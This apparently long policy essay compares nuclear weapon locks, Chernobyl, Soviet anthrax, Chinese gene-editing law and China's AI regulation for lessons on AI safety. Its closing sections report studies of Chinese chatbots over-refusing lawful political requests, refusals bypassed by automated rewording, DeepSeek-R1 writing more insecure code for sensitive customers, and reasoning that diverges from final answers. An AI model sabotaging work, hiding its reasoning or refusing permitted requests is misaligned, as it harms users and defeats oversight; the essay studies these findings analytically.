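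A missile loaded in a silo may not have a warhead. Kristensen and his co-authors also searched commercial satellite images and found no widespread loading, though they say this does not rule it out. They doubt that Xi Jinping would give warheads to the Rocket Force in normal times, since he has been purging its commanders for corruption. *Continuity and Change in China’s Nuclear Posture* (2026) likewise treats the American worst-case predictions as possible but not necessarily the most likely.

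The new posture still gives China a reason to store warheads near their missiles. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so a silo in Xinjiang that must fire within minutes cannot use a warhead stored in Shaanxi. Kristensen and colleagues note that China is building underground facilities at its new silo fields which could store warheads, and that the brigades there probably attach the warheads on site. Even without a formal change of policy, the distance between a warhead and its missile could shrink from hundreds of kilometres to a few. China would then depend much more on its locks, if it has any.

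There are signs that China is starting to put speed ahead of control in its nuclear forces. *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026) mentions a Rocket Force research official who won praise for removing security measures that slowed down command. Those measures may have had nothing to do with locks on warheads, but pressure for speed tests whether a state will keep a safety measure after it becomes a disadvantage. China kept such measures for decades despite the disadvantage, mainly because its leaders feared disobedience more than a first strike. They may now be changing their minds about which is worse.

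### Why did Russia get help when China and Pakistan did not?

Friendship does not explain the pattern well. The United States described PALs to the Soviet Union at one of the worst moments of the Cold War, but withheld them from Pakistan when Pakistan was its partner in the war in Afghanistan.

Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and after the attacks of September 2001 American officials feared that extremists might get hold of one. The United States paid for training and for equipment to guard nuclear sites but did not supply permissive action links. Pakistani officials worried that an American device might contain a hidden switch that could disable their weapons. American officials worried about the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids helping a country outside the five recognised nuclear powers to make nuclear weapons.

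Under the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange, American and Russian weapons laboratories worked together from 1994 to 2007 to protect warheads from accidents and theft. Their scientists had begun visiting each other's laboratories in 1992 and knew each other well enough to discuss problems that both countries kept secret.

Ding attributes this to a change in the technology. In 1962 a PAL was simply a coded switch between the crew and the arming circuit. An engineer who heard it described could build one for his own country's weapons, without either side showing the other a warhead. By the 1990s a good PAL was part of the weapon's internal design. To help with one, American scientists would have had to learn how the other country's warheads worked and reveal something about their own, including what makes a lock hard to bypass. Much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning people learn it by doing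 the work and cannot fully write it down. Even enemies can therefore share a simple idea by describing it, but sharing a complex device requires people who trust each other and work side by side. American scientists had years to build that trust with Russian scientists but not with Chinese ones.

This fits all four cases, but four cases cannot rule out other explanations. The Cox Report would have made any nuclear help to China politically toxic, even help with a lock as simple as the one from 1962. The NPT was an obstacle to helping Pakistan, but less of one with China, which the treaty recognises as a nuclear power. Russia was also unusual in the 1990s, because its laboratories were short of money and Washington feared that its warheads might go missing. The Soviet case counts as a successful transfer only if the American description affected Soviet weapons, which is likely but unproved.

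Complexity, unlike politics, explains why a public speech could be enough in 1962 but was no longer enough thirty years later. An American official could have repeated McNaughton's speech word for word in 1995 without any risk, but the Chinese scientists already knew that PALs existed and were asking how to build good ones.

### Do safer weapons invite more risk?

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers responded to compulsory car safety equipment by driving more dangerously, which cancelled much or all of the benefit. The same could happen with nuclear weapons, and Stafford and colleagues found a similar effect in their model of rivals with a dangerous technology. A government that keeps its warheads in a mountain because it does not trust its officers may send them out to the missiles once it has reliable locks.

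PALs can increase the total risk of misuse if they give a government the confidence to field more warheads. Suppose that each unlocked warhead in the field has a 1 in 1,000 chance of misuse in a year, and that a PAL cuts this to 1 in 10,000. The total risk is about 1% a year for 10 unlocked warheads and about 2% for 200 locked ones. PALs also don't protect against false alarms. If a satellite registers sunlight as a launch, a government whose missiles are ready to fire within minutes could start a war by mistake, and the locks would not stop it because the order to fire would be authorised. Richter and Tom think that China probably has no firm rule that two independent kinds of sensor must confirm an attack before it retaliates.

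Frketic and his co-authors list other objections to helping a nuclear newcomer, including that it rewards proliferation and could give away American secrets. They answer that Washington had overcome such problems before, and that its help has arguably contributed to the absence of any accidental or unauthorised detonation. That absence is weak evidence that the help worked, since countries that received none have had no such detonation either.

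A better reply to Peltzman's argument is that governments choose risky postures mainly for other reasons. Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, argues from Chinese sources that Beijing is expanding its force mainly because it fears that American missile defences and precise weapons could leave it unable to strike back. If that is right, China would have built the silos with or without locks, and a locked missile in a silo is better than an unlocked one. China's past conduct also supports this reply. If it did acquire locks around the 1990s, it still stored its warheads separately for decades afterwards, although the Peltzman effect should have led it to move them.

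In the example above, the government would have to field more than ten times as many warheads before the locks made misuse more likely overall. A donor can reduce the danger further by choosing what to share. Fire-resistant containers and better depot guards make accidents and theft less likely without making a weapon any quicker to use. PALs are a harder case because an owner who trusts them can tolerate a more dispersed force. In Europe, American PALs made it easier to leave bombs on allied bases. The objection that locks encourage larger or more dispersed forces is therefore a reason to watch what a rival does with its locks, but not a good reason to prefer that the rival have none.

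### What carries over to AI

The motive is the part of the nuclear case that applies best to AI. Even without a treaty or shared ethics, Soviet and Chinese leaders wanted control over their own weapons, and China sought help from its adversary to get it. A ruler who fears that a general might misuse a missile has similar reasons to fear that someone might misuse a military AI agent.

Ding's distinction between simple ideas and complex devices probably applies to AI as well. Any competent laboratory can follow the one-sentence advice to put an agent's stop control on a channel that the agent cannot alter. But a method for detecting deception inside a particular frontier model may depend on the model's training data, its internal structure and the habits of the team that built it. Teaching a rival to use such a method could mean revealing how the model was made, which is the same difficulty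 that PALs raised in the 1990s. AI researchers do have one advantage over weapons scientists, because they publish much of their safety work.

But engineers can test a PAL by entering a wrong code and checking that the weapon stays locked. Nobody has an equally conclusive test for whether an AI system will do as its owner intends in a situation it has never met, so a government could sincerely adopt an alignment method that does not work. A PAL also adds nothing to a bomb's explosive power, while a method that makes an AI follow instructions more reliably usually makes it more useful, including for war. States therefore have more reason to adopt such a method, but a rival that has it also has more reason to keep it secret.

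Nuclear locks also guard an inert object against people, whereas a capable AI agent may itself find a way around its restrictions while pursuing its task. China could fall back on storing warheads in a mountain depot because a stored warhead still deters an enemy. An AI system is useful only while it is running, so a state that cannot lock its AI has no equally easy way to keep it safe and still benefit from it.

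## What do reactors, biological weapons and gene editing show about safety without agreement?

Soviet leaders had a personal reason to lock their nuclear weapons, because they feared their own officers. Few dangerous technologies threaten rulers so directly. The main danger is more often an accident. The Soviet Union repaired its reactors after Chernobyl, but it kept making biological weapons after a leak killed dozens of its citizens. China tightened its law after one of its scientists produced the first gene-edited babies. These outcomes depended on who was harmed, whether the public knew, and what the government would lose by changing course.

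### A reactor that sped up when it boiled

In a nuclear reactor, splitting atoms release neutrons, which split more atoms. Slow neutrons do this best, so most reactors contain a "moderator" that slows them down. In most Western reactors the cooling water is also the moderator, so the reaction weakens if the water boils away. The RBMK, the Soviet design used at Chernobyl, was cooled by water but used graphite as its moderator. World Nuclear Association's *RBMK Reactors* explains that when the water turned to steam, it absorbed fewer neutrons, leaving more to split atoms, while the graphite kept slowing them down. The extra power boiled more water, which raised the power further.

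Engineers measure this effect in units of β, the share of neutrons that emerge with a delay. A reaction that depends on these late neutrons changes slowly enough for people and machines to control it. If it gains more than 1 β, it can sustain itself without them, and its power can multiply within a fraction of a second. In an RBMK in its usual operating state, losing all the cooling water would have added 4 to 5 β, according to *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency. A Soviet commission whose findings the report reprints traced this to the wish to get more energy from each load of fuel, which made the reactor cheaper to run.

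The control rods had a different fault. A length of graphite hung below the neutron-absorbing part of each rod. When operators pulled a rod all the way out, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. In an emergency shutdown, the rod took 18 seconds to move all the way down, and the graphite pushed this water aside as it went. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction at the bottom of the core sped up before the absorbing part of the rod arrived.

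On 26 April 1986 the crew of Chernobyl's fourth reactor ran a test at low power with almost all the rods withdrawn. The power surged to about 100 times the reactor's rated capacity and destroyed it. The IAEA's advisers could not establish what started the surge, but they thought the emergency shutdown had probably made it much worse. Soviet officials soon reported 31 deaths, 203 people with acute radiation sickness and 135,000 evacuees, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes*. *Top Secret Chernobyl* (Savranskaya, 2020) cites two very different estimates of the eventual death toll, a United Nations study's 4,000 among evacuees and clean-up workers and Greenpeace's 200,000.

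### Warnings that changed nothing

Soviet engineers had known about both flaws for years. An accident at a Leningrad RBMK in 1975 had revealed major weaknesses in the design, but the staff at Chernobyl never learned what caused the accident. The Chernobyl plant released radiation in 1982, and the KGB, the Soviet security service, took measures "to prevent panic and provocative rumors", according to Rappler's *Unsealed Soviet archives reveal cover ups Chernobyl plant before disaster* (2021).

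Secrecy was only part of the problem. In 1983, engineers at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania discovered that the control rods could briefly speed up the reaction. The chief designer told the other RBMK plants and promised to correct the fault, but never did. The IAEA's advisers write that people widely believed the dangerous conditions would never arise. Until 1984, the office that supervised nuclear safety belonged to the ministry responsible for the reactor's design, so objecting to the design would have meant criticising its own superiors.

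After the disaster, the Soviet Union made the repairs on all its remaining RBMKs. Engineers put 80 to 90 extra neutron absorbers in each core and compensated with more highly enriched fuel, which cut the effect of lost water to about 1 β. They replaced the control rods with a design that left no water below the graphite, shortened a full shutdown from 18 seconds to 12, and added 24 fast rods that act in under 2.5 seconds. The IAEA's advisers mostly had to rely on what Soviet officials told them about these changes, but the World Nuclear Association reports that tests at Ignalina and Leningrad in 1987 and 1988 confirmed that the fast rods worked.

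The Soviet government took much longer to admit the fault than to fix it. According to Savranskaya, the head of the official investigation told the Politburo on 3 July 1986 that RBMKs were "potentially dangerous". But in August, Soviet experts in Vienna put almost all the blame on the operators and did not mention the flaw in the rods. They acknowledged it in 1987, after Western analysts had apparently worked it out.

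The repairs have lasted, but Russia did only the cheaper part of what it could have done. RBMKs still lack Western-style containment buildings, which would hold in radioactive material after an accident. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Russia*, the remaining units have had their operating lives extended to about 45 years and should close by the mid-2030s. Lithuania closed its two reactors in 2004 and 2009 because the European Union made this a condition of membership. Russia faced no such condition and kept its reactors running.

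Chernobyl also prompted the world's nuclear operators to form the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), whose members send experts to review one another's plants. Nearly all the operators sent representatives to its founding in Moscow in May 1989. "It is sad that we have needed accidents to persuade us," said Lord Marshall, the head of Britain's electricity board, according to the Los Angeles Times' *P.M. Briefing*. WANO says it was founded because an event at one plant affects every plant. That reason appeals to operators' self-interest, since a disaster at one plant can turn voters against reactors everywhere.

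The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) is an agreement among operators rather than governments. It comes close to turning a shared practice into a norm, because operators expect to answer to their peers. It has also survived Russia's invasion of Ukraine, although the Chernobyl plant moved from WANO's Moscow centre to its Paris centre in July 2022 (Chornobyl NPP, *ChNPP changes its affiliation to the WANO Paris Centre*, 2022). Governments did, however, negotiate a treaty on warning neighbouring countries about accidents, within five months of the 1986 Chernobyl disaster.

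### The weapon that only one side gave up

In November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and keep only defensive research, though no treaty required it. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter its enemies, while biological weapons were cheap enough for much poorer countries to make. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* suggests that American planners feared the spread of a "poor man's atomic bomb". Secret American trials had shown that biological weapons could kill on a massive scale, so on this account Nixon misled other governments by implying that the weapons had little military use.

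Soviet leaders drew the opposite conclusion. At the end of 1971 they approved a huge expansion of their own programme, and a few months later they signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, from the Federation of American Scientists, describes by far the largest and most sophisticated programme of its kind, one that lasted at least into the 1990s. The treaty did not help expose it, because the two superpowers had removed on-site inspections from an earlier British draft.

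Nixon's example failed partly because Soviet officials didn't believe it. According to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who interviewed former Soviet weapons scientists for their history of the programme, argue that officials increased anthrax production because they wrongly thought the United States was doing the same. Their suspicion wasn't absurd, since a government that intended to cheat would also have announced that it was stopping, and the Soviet Union did much the same in 1972. But false beliefs can't explain the whole programme, which began in the 1920s.

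### Sverdlovsk

In April 1979, people in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million, began dying of anthrax. Officials blamed contaminated meat. To test this explanation, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues visited the city in 1992 and 1993 and worked out where the victims had been (*The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, 1994). Of the 66 patients they could place, 60 had lived or worked in a narrow strip about 4 kilometres long, which ran south from a military microbiology facility called Compound 19. Sheep and cattle had died along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

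Five of the victims who lived and worked elsewhere had attended reserve training that began beside the facility on Monday 2 April. The wind blew along the line for most of that day, but hardly ever during the rest of the month. Meselson and colleagues concluded that anthrax spores had escaped from Compound 19, most likely that Monday.

A government list for compensating families had 68 names. The researchers removed three people whose tissue samples did not support a diagnosis of anthrax and added one unidentified man, for a total of 66 deaths. Soviet doctors who visited the United States in 1988 had reported 64, so the official count was nearly right, though the official cause was false.

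More people probably died because of the cover-up. The military did not tell even the local health authorities what had happened, and Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* argues that the authorities might have saved more people if they had known. The KGB confiscated the medical records. In 1992 Russian President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the region's Communist Party chief during the outbreak, said the KGB had admitted that military work was the cause.

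This accident killed more people than Chernobyl did by the official early count, and every known victim was a Soviet citizen. But the few party leaders and generals who could have ended the programme wanted the weapon, and they did not have to defend the programme because it was secret. The treaty gave them another reason to lie, because admitting the leak would have meant admitting a violation.

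The Soviet Union could also reduce the danger to its own cities without giving up anthrax. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the programme who later defected to the United States, wrote that production moved from Sverdlovsk to a remote site in Kazakhstan. An accident can give a state a selfish reason to handle a weapon more carefully without giving it a reason to stop making it. That distinction matters for AI because testing a system and holding back its development are very different sacrifices.

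### China after the gene-edited babies

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He had tried to make them resistant to HIV by disabling a gene called CCR5. A third child with edited genes was born in 2019. The edits did not match the natural mutation that gives resistance, and gene editing can also damage other parts of the genome. Any harm would fall on these children and their descendants.

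Chinese guidelines from 2003 already banned starting a pregnancy with a genetically altered embryo, but they carried no serious penalty. Prosecutors therefore charged He Jiankui with practising medicine illegally, and in December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan.

Chinese lawmakers then filled the gap. Since January 2021, Article 1009 of the Civil Code has required research on human genes and embryos to respect health, ethics and the public interest. Two months later, an amendment to the Criminal Law made it a crime to implant an edited or cloned embryo, with up to seven years in prison for the worst cases. The science ministry's 2024 guidelines again ruled out the clinical use of edited embryos. A broader regulation, in effect since May 2026, requires institutions to register clinical research on new biomedical techniques and to get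 approval before offering them as ordinary treatment.

Concern for China's reputation explains why the first response was so fast. The website of *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, praised the twins' birth as a breakthrough, then deleted the article as condemnation spread. More than 100 Chinese scientists signed a letter warning that the experiment had damaged the standing of Chinese research.

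Officials also wanted control over scientists. Provincial investigators stressed that He Jiankui had deliberately evaded supervision and that the experiment relied on a forged ethics certificate. Rules issued in 2019 restrict foreigners' access to Chinese genetic samples, which has more to do with controlling a national resource than with protecting babies.

It is harder to tell how much ethics mattered, because officials would cite it whatever their motives. But the 2003 ban came long before the scandal, and a government that cared only about control could have licensed trusted hospitals to edit embryos. Reputation also seems a poor explanation for rules that Beijing was still tightening in 2026, when few foreigners were paying attention.

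Self-interest only partly explains this case, because the norm came first. The twins were healthy as far as anyone could see, and without a widely shared belief that He had done something wrong, the Chinese press might have gone on celebrating him. The ban also hasn't yet put China at a disadvantage. American start-ups began raising money for embryo-editing research in 2025, and if they succeed, China will have a reason to reconsider.

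### When did governments act on their own?

Four conditions seem to have made unilateral action more likely. The table splits the Soviet reactor case in two, because the government ignored the flaws before 1986 and repaired them afterwards.

| Case | Serious harm at home | Public accident | Cheap fix | No valued military advantage lost | What the government did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet reactors before 1986 | Limited | No | Yes | Yes | Ignored the flaws |
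| Soviet reactors after 1986 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Repaired them |
| American biological weapons, 1969 | No | No | Yes | Mostly | Gave them up |
| Soviet biological weapons after 1979 | Yes | No | Yes | No | Kept them |
| Chinese embryo editing after 2018 | Possible | Yes | Yes | Yes | Made it a crime |

The two reactor rows are the most useful comparison because the design and the available repairs were the same. The difference was that the Chernobyl accident was too large to hide. Fallout reached Sweden, 900 miles away, in about a day, and Swedish experts told the world. The anthrax from Sverdlovsk travelled about 50 kilometres and never left the Soviet Union, so Moscow could keep up its cover story for 13 years. Mikhail Gorbachev's policy of greater openness may also have contributed to the different outcome after Chernobyl.

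In every case where a government acted, it gave up little or nothing that its armed forces valued. After Sverdlovsk, acting would have meant giving up something they did value, and the accident was also not public, so the case doesn't show which factor mattered more. A public failure of a hospital's AI system would be more like Chernobyl, and a hidden failure of a secret military system would be more like Sverdlovsk.

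Three chosen cases cannot establish a general law. Four yes-or-no conditions can combine in 16 ways, but the table has only five rows, three of them from one country. The cases are also famous because something dramatic happened. Governments may have quietly fixed many other dangers, or had accidents that they kept secret. Calling a repair "cheap" also relies partly on hindsight, since it looks affordable once a government has paid for it.

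The cases are more useful for disproving simple rules than for proving them, because one counterexample is enough to disprove a rule. The Soviet Union kept its biological weapons program after the deadly accident at Sverdlovsk, so such an accident at home doesn't always make a state give up a dangerous technology. Nor is one necessary, since Nixon renounced US biological weapons without one.

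## Does political control of AI output also make AI safer?

The Soviet government repaired its reactors only after a disaster it could not hide. China's government regulated chatbots within eight months of ChatGPT's release, before any had caused a disaster. It acted early because a chatbot that will discuss the Tiananmen massacre with anyone who asks weakens the Communist Party's control of information. To prevent this, officials built a system of filing, testing and inspection for public AI services. That system might also catch dangers unrelated to politics, or it might mainly produce chatbots that avoid embarrassing the party.

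### What the law requires

Chinese rules on algorithms that took effect in March 2022 require companies to file details of their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) if their services could sway public opinion or mobilise people. Almost any popular chatbot offered to the Chinese public could do so.

The main regulation is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023. Services must uphold the "Core Socialist Values", an official list of virtues that includes patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. They may not produce content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Providers must also complete a security assessment before launch. The Measures do not cover AI that a company or university develops but does not offer to the mainland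 public, so a laboratory could use a very powerful model internally without filing anything under them.

Registration is the step that can stop a launch, because the company needs approval before opening the service to the public. By November 2025, 611 AI services and 306 apps had completed it, according to *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026) by CEIAS, a Slovak research institute that studies Asia.

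Other duties apply once the chatbot is running. Since September 2025, providers have had to label AI-generated text, pictures, sound and video with both a visible mark and a hidden one in the file's data. Another rule, in force since 15 July 2026, covers AI companions that offer continuous emotional interaction. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, explains that this rule bans virtual partners and virtual relatives for minors and requires parental consent for users under 14. The draft had also required a human to take over the conversation if a user seemed suicidal. The final version requires only "necessary intervention measures" and a call to a guardian or emergency contact, which companies will find much easier.

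All these rules are binding. The CAC can fine a company or shut it down, and the Interim Measures also rely on penalties in older laws on cybersecurity and data. Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* describes a campaign against AI abuses that began in April 2025. The CAC reported afterwards that the developer Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that the security company 360 had become better at blocking political and pornographic content.

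### Inside the pre-launch test

TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) turned these general duties into numbers. TC260 is China's national cybersecurity standards committee, which works under the CAC's guidance. A national standard based on its document, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), took effect in November 2025 and kept the same thresholds. It lists 31 risks in five groups:

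| Group | Risks | Minimum questions per risk | Minimum questions in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of socialist core values | 8 | 50 | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 | 450 |
| Commercial violations, such as breach of copyright | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights, such as privacy | 7 | 20 | 140 |
| Inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services, such as medicine | 2 | 20 | 40 |
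| **All** | **31** | | **1,130** |

To pass, the company in Chengdu would have to take five steps:

1. *Clean the training data.* The company samples each source and rejects any in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". It filters the rest, partly with a list of at least 10,000 keywords that it updates every week. Staff then check at least 4,000 items, of which 96% must be clean, and software checks at least a tenth of the data, of which 98% must be clean.
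2. *Write the questions.* The company needs at least 2,000, updated monthly. The minimums in the table add up to only 1,130, so it can choose the subjects of the other 870.
3. *Grade the answers.* Staff grade the model's answers to at least 1,000 questions, and software does the same with a sample of at least that size. In each sample, 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.
4. *Check the refusals.* The company writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer, and tries at least 300 of each. If it tries exactly 300, the model must refuse at least 285 of the first kind and at most 15 of the second.
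5. *Sign the report.* TC260's 2024 document requires signatures from the company's legal representative, the head of the safety assessment and the head of its legal part. The company must also have a procedure for testing again after important updates.

The fourth step goes beyond simple censorship by testing whether a model answers the questions it should. These questions must cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so on paper a model that avoids politics altogether will fail. But CEIAS points out that the questions are not public and that companies most likely write their own. A company can therefore choose easy ones.

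Only three of the 31 risks are plainly political: inciting subversion, harming national security or the national image, and undermining unity or stability. The other five in the first group are terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and pornography, false information, and anything else the law prohibits. Officials could stretch the last two to cover much political speech. Between three and eight of the risks are therefore political. The largest group of risks concerns discrimination.

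None of the 31 risks is a dangerous capability, such as designing a pathogen, breaking into a network or escaping human control. A request for bomb-making instructions might count as promoting terrorism, but a company can meet its quota of terrorism questions without including one. The 2024 document did tell providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive people or copy itself, and to pay attention to the use of AI for malware and biological or chemical weapons. But it set no test for these dangers, and the 2025 standard dropped the passage. Other Chinese documents have since addressed them.

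The 90% pass mark would also be much too low for such dangers. A chatbot that gives 100 bad answers in 1,000 can pass, which may be tolerable if the bad answers are insults but not if they are working instructions for making a virus. Because the test covers only a model's answers to questions, an AI agent that ignores an order to stop could still get full marks.

The standard's legal status is ambiguous. The T in its code, GB/T 45654, marks it as recommended rather than compulsory, but CEIAS considers it more than advisory because companies have to meet it to register. Translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), who worked from the State Administration for Market Regulation's text, doubt that its stricter parts are enforceable while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release new models so fast.

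### What a safety regulator could reuse

To test whether each new chatbot would help users make biological weapons, a government would normally need a new law, a register of developers, trained examiners and companies willing to cooperate. China already has most of these. Officials could add this risk to the 31 that companies must already test for, and hundreds of companies would then have to write test questions about it before their next launch.

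The technical methods used for political control can also be used for safety. The 2025 standard suggests that developers find questions that make a model misbehave, use them to improve the model and then test it again. It also recommends fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Western laboratories use the same methods to make models refuse dangerous requests, so an engineer who has trained a model not to discuss Tiananmen knows roughly how to train it to refuse questions about nerve gas.

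Some of the standard's requirements are ordinary safety engineering with no political purpose. Companies must inspect their models for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour, and must prepare emergency measures. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft the standard alongside a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, so China's leading developers are used to discussing such requirements with the state.

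The political system has also produced a way to handle AI incidents. In September 2025 TC260 published guidelines that sort incidents into four levels of severity and tell companies to report significant ones to regulators. Most of the incidents they cover involve forbidden content, data leaks or cyberattacks, but the examples of forbidden content include an AI system that shares hacking techniques. AI Safety in China notes that the guidelines do not mention loss of control, but argues that they build reporting channels and response teams that could later handle more advanced risks.

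That argument is convincing for the administrative parts. A filing system, a signature from a named manager and a duty to test again after updates work much the same way whatever the danger. It is less convincing for the examiners' skills, because a list of 10,000 keywords will not reveal a model that behaves well during a test and differently afterwards. Officials also have the wrong incentives, since they probably have more to fear from missing a joke about Xi Jinping than from missing a biological risk that no test covers. Pan and Xu quote a Carnegie Endowment finding that the CAC's specialist teams concentrated on whether models gave suitable answers to political questions.

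### What the refusals measure

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each question in up to 100 separate conversations for most models. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, while the five American models refused at most 2.8% of the time. DeepSeek refused about 36% of the time and gave completely inaccurate answers about another 22% of the time. The American models in that comparison gave completely inaccurate answers 6% to 10% of the time. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

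Some of those errors may be ordinary mistakes, and Pan and Xu stress that they have not proved that regulation caused the refusals. Chinese training data already lacks much of what censors have deleted. *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026) found a related effect, with commercial models giving more favourable answers about China's leaders when people ask in Chinese. But in Pan and Xu's study, the gap between Chinese and American models was much larger than the gap between languages, and it shrank on 30 less sensitive questions. The Chinese model with the fewest refusals was the only one released before the Interim Measures took effect, though its academic origins may also have mattered. Regulation is the most likely explanation for much of the difference between Chinese and American models.

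A more careful experiment separates censorship from general caution. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition, and changed only the names of the cities and the government. Four recent Chinese models refused 86% of the requests set in China, 24% of those set in a foreign democracy and 28% of those set in an invented country. American models also refused requests about China more often than the others, but refused only 23% of them. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) found a similar pattern in an older Chinese model, Qwen 2.5, which refused questions that were sensitive in China but answered equivalent ones about France.

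Petitions in Shanghai are no more harmful than petitions in Atlanta, so the models were evidently avoiding risk to the Chinese government rather than harm to people. They also refused 54% of requests to organise people in *support* of the government, but only 24% of requests to express support. Earlier research on Chinese censorship similarly found that censors worry more about people gathering than about criticism.

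However, the models were cruder than human censors. They refused 42% of requests for criticism that involved no mobilisation, although three of the four models could tell criticism from mobilisation about 95% of the time when Liu and colleagues asked them to classify the requests. Liu and colleagues think developers may block too much because they face worse consequences for blocking too little. Overblocking also hurts the regime, since rulers learn from complaints about corrupt officials and failed policies.

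The strict refusals were also easy to get around. In a separate test using requests for help with things like coups and surveillance, an automated program reworded the requests that Chinese models had refused in English and got answers to 74.5% of them. Claude and Gemini, which were not the strictest models, resisted much better. These preliminary results count against the idea that political training produces good safeguards as a by-product. Weak refusals may be enough for censorship, because most people give up after one refusal, but a safeguard against biological weapons has to stop the few who keep trying.

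Outsiders can therefore mistake censorship for safety. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), which tests whether 19 models will help with political influence campaigns, treats refusals as a good sign. It found that models from two Chinese developers seemed cautious partly because they avoided claims critical of China, including claims that mainstream Western media had reported. A regulator who relied on the overall score would overestimate how safe those models are.

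### Slogans and insecure code

Political training can also spoil answers that censors had no reason to worry about. In April 2026, CEIAS asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 37 countries and territories. When asked how Australia views the international order, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 began with Australia but soon turned to praising Chinese foreign policy under the Communist Party. On the ten most sensitive topics, official Chinese messaging replaced much or all of the real answer in 24% of cases in English and 59% in Mandarin. Questions about food and geography rarely caused problems, except when they were about Taiwan.

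The experiment is limited because an AI model, Claude, graded the answers, CEIAS asked each question only once per language, and the questions went through a reseller whose suppliers may add their own instructions. Results also varied by developer. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 failed about 14% of the most sensitive questions in either language, while Kimi failed 41% in English and 83% in Mandarin. Qwen's result suggests that a company can satisfy the regulator without filling its answers with slogans.

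Beijing has its own reasons to dislike a model that answers questions about Australia with slogans praising China. A Chinese diplomat who asks in Mandarin how Kenya's government treats its opposition needs information about Kenya. Unless someone at Moonshot wanted the model to produce these slogans, they are an alignment failure in the ordinary sense that the model is not doing what its developer intended.

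The most alarming claim is that DeepSeek-R1 writes less secure code when a prompt contains politically sensitive words. The American security company CrowdStrike tested this in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). It gave the model 50 programming tasks with 121 different descriptions of the customer and ran every combination five times, for a total of 30,250 requests. The descriptions had no bearing on the tasks. Serious vulnerabilities appeared in 19% of the code when the prompt had no sensitive words, and in 27.2% when the customer was an industrial control system in Tibet.

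CrowdStrike calls the Tibet increase almost 50%, but the rate of flawed answers rose from 19% to 27.2%, an increase of 43%. With 50 tasks run five times each, that is 68 flawed answers out of 250, compared with 47 or 48 at the baseline rate. A gap this large would seldom arise by chance in a single comparison, but it is more likely to appear somewhere among 121 descriptions, and five attempts at the same task are not independent. CrowdStrike found significant effects for several triggers, including Uyghurs and the banned religious movement Falun Gong, so the effect is probably real, but the Tibet figure may exaggerate it. Another AI model graded the answers, and it identified vulnerable code correctly in 91% of the 85 answers that a human also checked.

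The cause is unknown. CrowdStrike doubts that DeepSeek trained its model to sabotage code. It suggests "emergent misalignment", in which training a model on one narrow kind of behaviour causes bad behaviour elsewhere. On this account, DeepSeek-R1 learned to associate certain groups with something bad and so did worse work for them. Another possibility is that good code written for customers in Tibet is rare in the training data. Liu et al. and CEIAS have since tested newer Chinese models, but on political answers rather than code, so it is unclear whether the problem has persisted.

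If CrowdStrike's explanation is right, political training creates a hidden fault of the kind a government should fear in its own systems. An industrial control system in Tibet, for example, most likely belongs to a Chinese company or the Chinese state. The pre-launch test would not reveal the fault, because insecure code is not among the 31 risks it covers.

CrowdStrike also found that DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases. It often planned a full answer in its written reasoning, then ended with a one-line apology. CEIAS cites a 2025 study by Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara that found sensitive facts in DeepSeek's reasoning which were missing from its final answers. These findings matter for human oversight because many safety researchers hope to catch dangerous behaviour by reading a model's reasoning, which is harder if training has taught the model to give answers that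 don't match its reasoning.

### Loyal to whom?

Even a model that was perfectly loyal to the party and produced no stray slogans or insecure code could endanger other people. It could identify dissidents for the police or write propaganda for use abroad. None of the 31 risks covers misuse by the state.

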